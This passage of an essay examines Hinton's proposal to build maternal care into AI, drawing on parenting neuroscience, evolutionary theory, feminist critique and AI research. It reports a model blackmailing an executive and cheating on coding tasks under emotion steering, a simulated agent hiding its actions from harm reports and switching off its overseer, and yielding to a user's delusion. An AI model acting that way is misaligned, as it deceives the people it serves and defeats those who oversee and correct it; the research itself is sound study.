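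Within three days, virgin female mice can learn to retrieve pups much faster. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports how long females took to bring scattered pups back to the nest on three consecutive days. On the first day, ten virgins took 402 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for six biological mothers and 57 for seven foster mothers. By the third day, the virgins took only 73 seconds, and their times did not differ significantly from the mothers'.

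Contact with pups does not always lead virgin rats to mother them. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, virgins that had lived with pups since the pups' birth still did not mother them eight or nine days later. Earlier experimenters had given each virgin fresh foster pups every day, which may explain the difference, but the time those virgins took to start mothering also varied widely, from two days to eleven.

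These experiments show that pregnancy quickly brings about caring behaviour that other rodents can develop more slowly, but not that rodents learn to care from nothing. Jamieson and Kohl describe a preprint that found that young mice abruptly begin to look after pups between their fourteenth and fifteenth days of life, whatever their social experience. This happens after immune cells in the brain have remodelled the connections to the cells involved in caring. These connections seem to develop by themselves, and contact with pups then helps bring them into use.

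### The brains of human parents

Researchers cannot experiment on people by removing their ovaries, so they compare brain scans. In *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure* (2016), Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues scanned 25 women before and after a first pregnancy, and 20 women who did not become pregnant. The mothers lost grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's cell bodies, mainly in regions that people use to understand others. The pattern was so consistent that a computer program could use it to identify without error which women had been pregnant. First-time fathers showed no such change.

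Despite losing brain tissue, the mothers did not do significantly worse on memory tests. The changes predicted how attached a mother said she felt to her baby, and they overlapped with areas that responded more strongly to pictures of her own baby than to pictures of other babies.

Later studies support the finding. *The effects of a second pregnancy on women’s brain structure and function* (Straathof, Halmans and colleagues, 2026) followed 40 women through a first pregnancy and 30 through a second, with 40 controls. In the affected areas, the median loss of volume was 3.1% after a first pregnancy and 2.8% after a second. *Pregnancy entails a U-shaped trajectory in human brain structure* (Servin-Barthet, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2025) studied 127 pregnant women and 20 women whose female partners were pregnant. In the pregnant women, grey matter dipped in late pregnancy and partly recovered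 after birth, in step with oestrogen levels. The non-pregnant partners, who also expected and then lived with a baby, did not show this pattern. The changes may last a long time, but the evidence for that is thin. *Do Pregnancy-Induced Brain Changes Reverse?* found most of them still present after six years in a sample of only seven mothers and five controls.

None of these studies shows that the loss of grey matter causes attachment, because a third factor, such as hormone levels or the mother's mental health, could affect both. The studies also did not measure whether a mother would put her baby's interests above her own, which is the part of motherhood Hinton wants to copy.

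If pregnancy were necessary for a parent's brain to respond strongly to a baby, fathers would lack the response. *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* (Abraham, Hendler and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 89 first-time parents: heterosexual mothers who did most of the childcare, heterosexual fathers who did less of it, and gay fathers who were raising a baby as its main carers, with no mother involved. The researchers filmed the parents with their babies, measured their oxytocin levels, and later scanned their brains while they watched the films (Los Angeles Times, *Caring for a baby changes a man's brain, study shows*, 2014).

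All the parents used broadly the same network of brain regions. The mothers had more activity in areas that process emotion, such as the amygdala, while the heterosexual fathers had more in areas used to work out what another person is thinking. The gay fathers had high activity in both, with an amygdala response similar to the mothers'. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on direct childcare had a stronger connection between the amygdala and a region involved in reading social cues. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*, a later review, notes that adoptive and biological gay fathers did not differ in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity.

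The study doesn't fully support the newspaper's headline. Abraham and colleagues did not scan the men before they became fathers, so men whose brains already responded strongly to babies may have chosen to do more of the childcare. Studies that scan the same fathers repeatedly are better evidence that caring changes their brains. Bales and colleagues describe several which found that fathers also lost grey matter, and that those who felt closer to their baby lost more. This conflicts with the result for fathers in Hoekzema's study. The samples are also small: one early study, which *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* also describes, had 16 fathers.

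### Why mothers hold back

A mother gives up food, rest and safety to care for her young, and she may do better to give one infant less care. Hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, and researchers get the same effect by activating the brain cells that drive hunger. These cells inhibit the medial preoptic area. Virgins that had already learned to look after pups did not attack them when hungry, so experience can make care more robust.

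The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why even a well-fed mother and her child can be expected to disagree about how much care the child gets. His subject was parental investment, which Sear defines as anything a parent does that benefits an offspring to the parent's detriment.

Take a mother who could breastfeed her child for another month. Let B be the amount by which this raises the child's chance of survival, and C the number of later surviving children she can expect to lose by putting off her next pregnancy. She shares half her genes with each child, so they all count equally, and natural selection favours a mother who goes on feeding as long as

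B > C

(The threshold was two in the example of Hamilton's rule because the benefit there came in grandchildren, who each share only a quarter of her genes.) The child shares all its genes with itself but only half with a full brother or sister. Selection therefore favours a child who goes on demanding milk as long as

B > ½ × C

Suppose C is 0.10. While the child is very young, B might be 0.30, and selection favours feeding for both mother and child. When B has fallen to 0.08, selection favours a mother who stops, because B is now less than C, and a child who protests, because B is still more than half of C, which is 0.05. By the time B is 0.03, the conflict has ended. But if the later children will have a different father, the child shares only a quarter of its genes with them, so its threshold drops to 0.025 and it should still protest at 0.03.

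Neither mother nor child has to do this arithmetic, since natural selection favors feelings and habits that have roughly the right effect. Trivers expected young animals to exaggerate their needs, for instance by crying as if they were hungrier than they are, and parents to become less responsive as a result. On this account, mothers have evolved to doubt the baby's cry, which Hinton treats as the baby's means of controlling its mother.

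The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has done most to apply this way of thinking to human mothers. In *Mother Nature* (1999), she argued that a woman's commitment to a newborn has always depended on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect and whether she already has a small child to feed. Her evidence included Europe's foundling homes, where parents left very large numbers of babies, many of whom died, and societies in which mothers sometimes killed newborns they could not raise. Hrdy did not think these women lacked normal maternal feelings; a mother who abandoned one baby in a bad year might be devoted to the next.

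Hrdy's *Mothers and Others* (2009) argues that human mothers evolved to raise children with others' help. A chimpanzee mother keeps her infant to herself for months, but human mothers in foraging societies let grandmothers, sisters and older children hold and feed the baby from early on. If Hrdy is right, the image of a lone mother giving unlimited care misrepresents how our species survived.

In *Father Time* (2024) Hrdy extended the argument to men. According to Bales and colleagues, she argues that time spent with babies and their mothers can fundamentally change men, and that human fatherhood varies with context. Jamieson and Kohl report that males help to raise the young in only 3% to 5% of mammal species. But the medial preoptic area is important for parenting in both sexes of several species, and some biologists trace its role back to early vertebrates that guarded their eggs. On that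 view, human fathers' care draws on a brain mechanism older than mammalian motherhood.

### Is the instinct a myth?

In her 2022 book *Mother Brain* and an essay for *The New York Times* that year, the journalist Chelsea Conaboy argued that the maternal instinct is a myth. In *The Deep Misogyny of the "Maternal Instinct"*, Moyer describes the belief Conaboy rejects as the idea that women are uniquely suited to raising children. In Motherly's *‘Maternal instinct’ is a myth*, Conaboy blames the idea on men "selling an image of what a mother should be" and calling it science. She thinks the myth harms women, since a mother who expects to feel tenderness immediately may conclude that something is wrong with her when she doesn't.

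According to Publishers Weekly's *Mother Brain*, Conaboy's main evidence is that the brain changes similarly in parents who have and have not carried a child, and that these changes take time. Findings in both rodents and people fit the claim that the changes take time, but the claim that they are similar is only partly right. Abraham and colleagues found similar brain activity in mothers and in fathers who were the main carers, but the dip in grey matter that Servin-Barthet and colleagues later found occurred only in women who had been pregnant.

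Michael Meaney, who studies the neuroscience of maternal care, goes as far as Conaboy, calling maternal instinct "sheer nonsense" in McGill University's *Dr. Michael Meaney featured in Toronto Star*. He attributes maternal motives to years of experience and to a mother's present surroundings, including her finances. Experience and surroundings clearly matter, but his claim that nothing about maternal behaviour is instinctive is hard to reconcile with the fact that young mice start caring for pups on schedule whatever their social experience.

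Conaboy's critics say that she rejects the biology along with the stereotype. The Deseret News accepts that cultural distortions around motherhood do damage, but complains that she reduces mothers' biological capacities to little more than a cultural construct. *Is maternal instinct a misogynistic myth* (2022), a post on the biology website Why Evolution Is True, objects that she never defines "maternal instinct".

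Most of the dispute depends on how "maternal instinct" is defined. The evidence is against a tenderness that every woman feels automatically and no man can feel, but an evolved disposition can be strong without being automatic or limited to one sex. Children have an evolved capacity for language, for example, but learn to speak only if other people speak to them. Similarly, evolution may have given mammals circuits for parental care that pregnancy primes in females and that contact with infants can activate in either sex. The sexes may still differ on average in how readily they begin to care for infants. Virgin female mice often look after pups unprompted, while virgin males typically attack them.

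### What a designer could borrow

Hinton's proposal requires only this weaker kind of instinct, because an engineer can choose the conditions in which a system develops. Two features of parental care look worth copying, and the first is sensitivity to need. A mother rat combines several senses to find and recognise her pups, so she can still care for them if one sense fails. Similarly, a system that watched for many signs of trouble would be harder to mislead than one that relied on complaints.

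The other is reward from someone else's wellbeing, but the rat is an imperfect model of this. A rat that presses a lever for pups is seeking contact with them, whether or not they are better off for it. Contact could evolve as a stand-in for their wellbeing because a mother who stays close to her young usually feeds and warms them. An AI system rewarded for contact with people might just keep them talking. Its designer would have to tie the reward to how well people fare, which is much harder to measure.

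A designer would not want to copy the conditions evolution placed on maternal care. A mother who gives up on an infant in a famine may leave more descendants than one who doesn't, but people would need a superintelligence most when resources were short. The designer could leave out any equivalent of the cells that promote attack, and might be encouraged by the experienced mice that stayed gentle when hungry. Removing every limit would also be a mistake. A mother who never weaned her first child would have less to give the second, and a system that devoted all its resources to one person would fail everyone else.

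Carers can bond with young that share none of their genes, which further weakens the kin-selection objection to Hinton. Mammals do not detect one another's genes directly. A ewe learns her lamb's smell in the first hours after birth, and if researchers temporarily shut down part of her amygdala during those hours, she has trouble recognising it later. The foster mice fetched pups as quickly as biological mothers did, and the adoptive fathers responded to their babies just as the biological fathers did.

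But a bond with particular individuals can make an animal hostile to others. Nursing mice attack unfamiliar adults to protect their litters. Prolactin and oxytocin, which promote nurturing, also activate cells that drive these attacks. Hinton wants caring AI systems to defend people against rogue ones. Their designers would have to keep a mother's readiness to defend her young while removing her tendency to treat any stranger as a threat.

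## Can care for people be built into a machine?

According to TechCentral.ie, Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks Hinton's proposal is implausible because maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The finding that mice without prolactin receptors stop caring for pups gives his argument some support, since computers have no hormones.

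### Does care need a body?

Functionalists reply that a mental state depends on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of. An artificial heart keeps a patient alive although it contains no muscle. Prolactin matters in a mouse because of its effect on certain brain cells, and a number in a program might have the same effect on parts of an artificial network. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this view of consciousness. In a passage quoted in Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, he says that consciousness depends on the brain's abstract causal organisation, which many physical materials could realise.

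Poczobut also quotes Thagard's remark that simulations of thinking may never be conscious, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". Thagard had made a longer case in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), arguing that real information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that does the work. This is a fair warning against assuming that a computer can do whatever a brain does. But it does not show that care has physical requirements beyond those of translation and programming, which computers already do.

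The comparison with waves fits some parts of care better than others. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, even though a simulated wave doesn't make anyone wet. When a nurse notices that a patient has stopped drinking and brings him water, her noticing and deciding may be like calculation, and a machine that did the same would have helped him. Her sympathy may be more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that AI is unlikely to become conscious along its current path, though he thinks this becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things. If he is right, a machine developed along the current path would probably help the patient without feeling anything.

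Hinton's proposal requires only that machines help people, but the help has to last. TechCentral.ie adds that simulated caring does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a reply to Hinton in *Psychology Today*, agrees with Thagard about the missing chemistry but says it is not the whole problem. It argues that simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas real care is not a means to something else. For example, a con man's sympathy ends when the victim's money runs out. This is a serious worry about AI, but designers can study what a machine's care depends on without deciding whether the machine has feelings.

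WORLD's *AI is not your mom* argues that selflessness can't be built into a machine because it has to be chosen. This may be a reason to give the machine no moral credit, but whether it chose to help would not matter much to someone it had pulled out of a fire.

### Emotions without hormones

A machine that acts caringly for strategic reasons and one that sincerely cares can behave alike for years, so researchers also need to look at what happens inside a system. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate", and told it to convey the emotion without using the word. To get a characteristic pattern of activity, or vector, for each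 emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions.

These patterns respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, the researchers varied only the dose in a user's message about having taken a painkiller, and the patterns changed as the dose became dangerous. They also wrote twelve messages about events such as a child's first steps, an eviction and the death of a dog, and all twelve activated the "loving" pattern just before the model replied.

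To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them, a technique called steering. In a scenario like the blackmail experiment that Hinton cited in his January lectures, the model blackmailed an executive in 72% of trials when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and in none when they weakened it or strengthened "calm". In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they made it strong. The model sometimes cheated without showing any desperation in its written reasoning, so a gentle tone is poor evidence of what causes a system's behaviour.

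The experiments count against Thagard's objection in one respect, because they show that something that works like an emotion can change what a machine does without a body or hormones. Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. They think it acquired the patterns mostly by learning to predict human writing, since knowing that a character is desperate makes it easier to predict what he will do.

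Other results fit Thagard's side better. The researchers found no emotional state that lasted through a conversation. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same patterns represent the emotions of the user, a fictional character and the model's own persona. A mother's attachment to her baby, by contrast, lasts while she reads a novel. The researchers caution that their method could have missed a lasting state, and that a model can look back at earlier text, which may partly substitute for one.

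Strengthening "loving" did not make the model a better carer either. A user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that painting disasters now frightened them. The unsteered model suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings a "profound gift" and advised the user to paint hope and healing. More generally, strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users who were wrong, while weakening them made it harsher. Ruddick's attentive love requires a mother to see her child as it is, and a carer who did the same for the painter would not have encouraged the delusion.

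Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly. They also suggest choosing early training texts that show healthy ways of handling emotion, which is close to what Hinton proposed in Vienna. They have not shown that either suggestion would work. Their evidence comes from one model, and steering pushes it into states it might seldom reach in ordinary use. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* makes a more modest proposal than designing a maternal AI, treating the findings as a possible source of ideas about what emotions do for people.

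### People as the parents

If models pick up emotional habits from what people write, people are already bringing them up in some sense. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it, since this might be easier than imitating an adult's. He wanted to produce intelligence, but in *Raising AI* (2025), the AI researcher De Kai extends the comparison to values and says that people should think of themselves as the parents of the systems that learn from them. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, has also compared her work to parenting.

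Casting developers as parents reverses the roles in Hinton's proposal, although developers might begin as the parents and end as the children. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that he wanted superintelligent systems to view people as parents view their children. The comparison with upbringing suits the early period, when developers can still correct the system, but it assumes that the system has an innate disposition to develop. An untrained neural network has no inborn schedule for developing care, as young mice do, and training it to be kind might only teach it what kind people say.

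In *Mammalian Value Systems*, published years before Hinton's proposal, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested thinking of human values as a mammalian inheritance that human intelligence and thousands of years of culture have added to. They drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified emotional systems that mammals share, including ones for care, play and distress at separation. A machine that knew about this inheritance would have a better first guess about what people want. If an old man kept ringing a helpline with trivial questions, the machine might infer that he was lonely.

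Sarma and Hay's idea is mainly about what a machine should understand, whereas Hinton's is about what it should want. A machine could understand loneliness very well and use that understanding to sell the old man a subscription. The company behind the commercial "Maternal Care Architecture" promotes it as a way to build maternal care into AI, but this claim is untested.

### Care as a mathematical problem

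Brian Christian's essay *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) connects human caregiving with researchers' attempts to define helpfulness mathematically. One such attempt is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from what she does. In a later version, the assistance game, the machine aims to satisfy her preferences but is uncertain what they are.

Uncertainty about a person's interests can give a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose an assistant could book an operation for a patient. It estimates a 60% chance that the operation would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks, and she knows her own interests, she will accept only if the operation would benefit her, so asking has an expected value of 0.6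 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability e. She then accepts a good operation with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

When e is 0.4, asking is worth 2, the same as booking at once. If the assistant estimates that she is wrong more often than that, it will expect to do better by not asking. A mother reasons the same way when she gives a two-year-old his antibiotics without asking whether he wants them. Uncertainty therefore keeps a machine deferential only while it rates people's judgement as reliable enough, and a superintelligence might rate ours very low.

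The calculation also takes the patient's preferences as fixed. Raising a child changes what the child wants, and a good mother tries to make those changes for the child's sake. A machine that aimed only to satisfy preferences might change people to make them easier to satisfy.

### LeCun's hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun would rather build the limits into the machine's design. In a LinkedIn post in August 2025, he described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", which LeCun had been proposing for years. The architecture of such a system would let it act only to pursue objectives people have given it, and only within guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. LeCun also wanted many simpler rules, such as one against running people over.

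LeCun had explained the mechanism in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A "world model" predicts the result of each possible action, a cost module scores the predictions, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest cost. Training can improve the predictions, but one part of the cost stays fixed and acts as a guardrail. For example, if a child ran in while a kitchen robot was carrying a knife, the world model would predict that the shortest route to the sink would bring the blade near the child. The guardrail would make that route unacceptable, so the robot would wait.

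LeCun compares his guardrails to animal instincts and drives, but a guardrail would stay as its designers wrote it, and a mouse's care for its pups varies with experience and hunger. Instinct also makes pups rewarding to the mouse, whereas a guardrail can work by ruling out some ways of pursuing an unrelated goal. Rewarding a system for human wellbeing and penalising it for harm, as the website illuminem suggests developers do, is closer to instinct in this respect.

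Submission is also the opposite of what Hinton wants. It could conflict with empathy if the owner told the machine to do something cruel, so designers would have to decide which guardrail takes priority. They would also have to define both guardrails, and a robot can't measure whether it is being empathetic the way it can measure its distance from a child.

### A mother network and a child network

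*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a November 2026 preprint by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary, combines a fixed boundary with an upbringing. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. He built a small simulated world in which a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after other people, then removed the mother to see what the child network retained from its training.

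At each step there is a 50% chance that someone in this world asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. It can give water to someone, swap the water for a fresh supply, or work on a task of its own. It gets a reward for the task and for being thanked by a person it serves. Some of the water is poisoned. A missed request counts as a "lapse", and giving anyone poisoned water counts as a poisoning.

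The child has three parts, which Balogh keeps separate:

- The vocabulary of harm grades what happens to the person. A poisoning gets 0, a lapse 0.2, and anything harmless 1. Balogh fixes these grades in advance, and neither network can change them.
- The measure of acceptability is a network that learns to score each action the child could take. It considers the worst harm that might follow if the child took the action and then chose as well as possible. If an action affects several people, the lowest score counts.
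- The policy learns to earn the child's own rewards. A veto limits it to actions that score at least one half. If no action reaches one half, it must take one of those with the highest score.

The mother teaches the measure by judging the child's proposals. When the child proposes something harmful, she carries out the right action herself and the child earns nothing more from that attempt. Balogh also tried a gentler method, in which the mother corrected the mistake and the child continued. Children taught this way did not learn to care, because she corrected their mistakes for them.

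The measure has to account for what happens later. For example, suppose someone has asked for a drink, two steps remain, and the water is poisoned.

| Action | What follows | Grade for this step alone | Score from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | The person drinks poison | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and do its own task | One step remains, which is too short to swap the water and serve it | 1 | 0.2 |
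| Swap the water | The child serves clean water on the next step | 1 | 1 |

Waiting does no immediate harm, but on the next step the child could only poison the person or let her go thirsty. The better of those outcomes scores 0.2, which is below the threshold of one half, so the only action left is to replace the poisoned water. The child found this action without being shown it and used it in every run when two steps remained. With one step left, no action reaches one half, and the veto makes the child let her go thirsty rather than poison her.

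### Why a veto and not a price

A designer could instead make harm unattractive, for example by multiplying the value of every harmful action by some fraction g. Balogh calls this a multiplicative gate. The child will still choose harm if

g × (J + r + F) > R + F

Here J is a one-off bonus for the harmful action, r is the ordinary pay for the child's task, R is the reward of being thanked, and F is what the child expects to earn later. In Balogh's example r is 1 and R is 3, which makes F about 31.2. At the last possible step, serving the person is worth R + F = 34.2 to the child. Ignoring her is worth r + F = 32.2, which a gate of one half reduces to 16.1, so the child serves her. But if ignoring her also brings a bonus of 40, it is worth (40 + 32.2) ÷ 2 = 36.1 after the gate, and the child lets her go thirsty.

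The child starts to prefer harm at a bonus of about 36. A gate of one hundredth raises that threshold to 3,391, and a gate of one millionth raises it to about 34 million, but a large enough bonus still makes the child prefer harm. A fixed penalty has the same weakness. With a penalty of 10, the child prefers harm once its task reward exceeds 13.

The veto removes forbidden actions before the child compares rewards, so no bonus, however large, can lead it to choose one. Balogh proves that a penalty can also work if the child's values have known upper and lower limits and the penalty is larger than the difference between them. A designer who cannot predict how much a future system might gain from harming someone does not know the upper limit.

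The veto also mattered when the measure was already correct. In one of Balogh's tests, three of five children without a veto were still poisoning people after long training, because they kept habits they had learned earlier. None of the five with a veto did.

### After the mother leaves

In the main test of whether care lasts, Balogh trained children in a world with two people, removed the mother, and moved the children to a world with four people. He then raised the reward for their own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the children did no more harm than was unavoidable. The measure works for strangers because Balogh gives it a description of each person's role, such as someone waiting for water with one step left, and leaves out names. Children that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases.

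Further learning might still blur distinctions that care depends on. To test this, Balogh added a second world, in which the child answers requests in words and one word is harmful. He trained the networks to represent harmful and harmless speech as similar. A protective rule accepted each proposed change to a network only if the network could still make all the required judgements with a margin to spare. In one run the rule rejected 72 of 120 changes completely.

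Balogh then ran three protected networks from 162 starting situations each, for a total of 486 episodes. The networks completed all 270 episodes in the speech world without a harmful word. Of the 216 episodes in the water world, 54 ended in a lapse because the child had no time left to prevent it. No episode in either world involved avoidable harm. Without the protective rule, two of the three networks came to forbid every action in some situations, and the third permitted harmful speech.

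A conventional program that calculated the consequences exactly made the same choices in every episode, so the learned measure was no better than a well-written safety program in these worlds. Its advantage is that the judgements persisted in a network that kept learning.

Another of Balogh's tests did not meet all the criteria he had registered in advance. One criterion was badly designed, because it required less harm than was possible in the test's world. But one of the five children also kept causing avoidable lapses. Its measure was trained only on the grade for each step, so it treated waiting with poisoned water as harmless. The later versions correct this by looking ahead.

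### Who tells the machine about harm?

Balogh also gave some children a way to hide what they did. A child that had learned from reports of harm hid its actions at almost every step, and reported harm fell to zero while real harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level. A child that had learned from what happened to people did no avoidable harm, though nobody had told it hiding was wrong. Many chatbots learn partly from users' ratings, which are a kind of report. An AI mother that was only averse to complaints would have the same weakness.

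Bad advice can corrupt the measure more gradually. Suppose that a share f of its lessons comes from a source that calls everything fine, and so gives a lapse a score of 1 instead of 0.2. The measure will settle at

0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f

which reaches the threshold of one half when f is 0.375. Beyond that point the child may let people go thirsty. For poisoning, the limit is one half. These figures hold for a simple measure whose lessons Balogh can count, and he warns against applying them to large language models. He cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed on a trait to another through number sequences that had nothing to do with it, usually when both had started from the same base model. A mother network might pass on its faults in the same way, without anyone seeing them in the lessons.

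### How far the result reaches

Balogh's guarantees apply to a finite world that he has described completely. People supply the terms for describing harm, and the child has a correct model of the results of its actions. Small changes to that world can break the guarantees. When two people could ask for water at once, the old scores let the child do its own task first, even though that left time to serve only one of them. When the water could run out, the scores let it waste the last dose on someone who had not asked. Each change required a new set of distinctions.

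A language model would have to recognise such situations from ordinary speech, without a complete list of possible harms. Someone who says "I'm fine" may need help, and Balogh leaves open whether a large model could identify that need reliably enough for his rules to apply.

The experiments also don't test Hinton's central worry, that the child becomes far more capable than its mother. Raising the reward for the child's own task gives it a stronger temptation but doesn't make it more intelligent. Balogh did test a child that can switch its mother off during its upbringing. The child does so once the reward for helping falls below about 82% of the reward for its own task. If thanks are worth 3, this happens when the task's reward exceeds about 3.7 per step. The veto does not prevent this, because the vocabulary of harm includes the people who need water but not the mother.

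Hinton claims that a caring system would not want to remove its own care. Balogh has no general result on whether his child would choose to keep the mechanism, and he assumes that the veto and the protective rule stay out of its reach. Hinton's tired mother would keep her instinct because she cares what happens to the baby. The child's policy includes no such concern, since it is directed at the child's own reward and the veto only limits how the child can earn it. In Balogh's final comparison, the protected children earned an average of 22.73 on their own tasks, while a child with no veto earned 68.67. A child that could remove the veto, and judged the change by its own reward, would remove it.

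## What do critics object to in taking the mother as the model?

Some critics would object to taking the mother as the model even if developers could build a machine that cared for people and would never modify itself to stop caring. Feminist critics object to what the comparison implies about women, and others object to a future in which adults live as a machine's children.

### The charge of sexism

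The technology columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls Hinton's idea sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She accepts that he is using the only model he can think of, but she thinks that adopting the comparison also means assuming that care is feminine, that women sacrifice themselves by nature, and that responsibility falls to mothers by default. She calls the proposal "an old move dressed as futurism", in which a patriarchal society builds dangerous systems and then imagines that adding a woman will make them safe.

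Hinton came closest to answering this charge in a late 2025 interview, before Boran wrote. According to Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that technology executives picture themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant, "probably female", who makes everything work while they get the credit. He compared them to the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and leaves the crew to work out how. He called wanting to stay in charge and keep AI subservient "a sort of classic male view of the world".

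Hinton's reply does not answer Boran's complaint about self-sacrifice. He believes he is replacing a sexist picture with a better one, and his AI mother is more powerful than a secretary. But both exist to look after somebody else, and he gives the mother no purposes of her own.

Hinton could meet much of the complaint by saying "parent", since a father is also far more capable than his baby and can be just as devoted to it. The word "mother" then adds only its associations, which Boran objects to. Hinton might answer that audiences grasp a mother's devotion faster, which is a reason to use the word in a speech, but he would still be telling large audiences that mothers put themselves last. Boran offers no evidence that this changes how anyone treats women, but it plausibly could. For example, a manager who believes that mothers live for their children by instinct may not offer a new mother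 a promotion.

Replacing "mother" with "parent" would not tell developers which parents to copy. Some critics of Ruddick complained that she had mistaken her own experience for that of mothers in general, and that white feminists often made this mistake. One mother may let her seven-year-old walk to school alone, while her neighbour considers this neglect. Both may love their children equally, but a machine that copied the neighbour would forbid people much more.

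### Who answers for the machine?

Boran also accuses Hinton of shifting responsibility. She wants "governance, accountability" and careful design, and thinks that people who imagine the machine as a selfless carer are avoiding the problem. *AI does not need “Mothers”. It needs maturity* (2025), first published on LinkedIn, is harsher. It argues that AI researchers dismissed ethics as "soft" for decades and, now that the harm is undeniable, expect mothers to supply what is missing. *Thoughts on Hinton* instead disputes Hinton's premises that machines that want control are imminent and that the remedy is more technology.

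The charge is weak as a criticism of Hinton himself. He asks nothing of actual mothers, since developers would do the work of making AI care. He also wants governance. According to Rogelberg, Hinton complained in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already "hardly any", and said the public should pressure governments. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to BetaKit, though he considers more powerful AI inevitable because it is so useful.

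The charge has more force against the future Hinton hopes for. Accountability means people can demand an explanation from whoever makes a decision and remove that person if the explanation is bad. Hinton recommends the mother as a model partly because nobody can fire her. If an AI mother cut off a town's electricity to keep a hospital running elsewhere, she might patiently explain her reasons to every resident, but they could not appeal to anyone above her or vote for someone else. They could still blame the company that built her, though it could no longer correct her.

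Boran does not think putting women in charge of AI companies would solve this. She says the divide is one of power, between a small, privileged group and everyone else, and that the systems would still reflect the views of the people who can afford to build them.

### From obliging assistants to a pregnant minister

Feminists had reason to be suspicious of female machines before Hinton spoke. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could* is named after the reply that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, used to give when a user called it a bitch. UNESCO warned that assistants with women's voices and submissive replies would encourage people to see women as obliging helpers.

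Companies have since changed some of this. Apple replaced the coy reply, and in 2021 it began asking American users to choose Siri's voice instead of giving them a female one by default. OpenAI and Google gave their chatbots names with no obvious gender, ChatGPT and Gemini, while Anthropic chose Claude, which is usually a man's name. In 2024, however, OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, complained that it sounded like hers.

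Ramona Vijeyarasa, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks the problem persists because default voices are still often female. In *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, Carroll reports Vijeyarasa's argument that women's voices, deferential answers and playful replies to insults create "a permissive environment for gendered aggression". Vijeyarasa cites a 2025 study that found up to 50% of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. That figure is the top of a range, and it measures only abuse of machines. A man who swears at his phone for mishearing him may never speak to a woman that way. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether they start to treat women the same way.

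Vijeyarasa's criticism is about a system's persona, not its dispositions. Developers could call a female persona a mother without making the system care about anyone.

Albania's government has come close to doing that. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that appears on screen as a young woman in traditional dress, and put it in charge of public procurement. The next month he announced that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, the same number as the seats his Socialist Party had won in that year's election. According to *AI does not need “Mothers”. It needs maturity*, each "child" would be a digital assistant for a member of parliament, which would inherit its mother's knowledge, follow debates and give advice in real time.

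The essay treats the announcement as a caricature of both gender and responsibility. The pregnancy is only a joke about copying the software. The complaint about responsibility fits Diella better than it fits Hinton. Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software cannot take bribes, but it also cannot resign or testify under oath. If a contract goes to the wrong company, someone will have configured the system, and Diella's title of minister makes it harder for the public to see who.

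### Mothers and citizens

The dispute over maternal AI repeats an older one among feminists about motherhood. A writer in Dissent recalls how she and a friend reacted to the same meetings in the early years of the women's movement. The friend felt she could finally value what had once been her shame, while the writer felt she no longer had to be a woman at all and need never become a mother. Ruddick's work appealed to women who shared the friend's feeling and worried those who shared the writer's.

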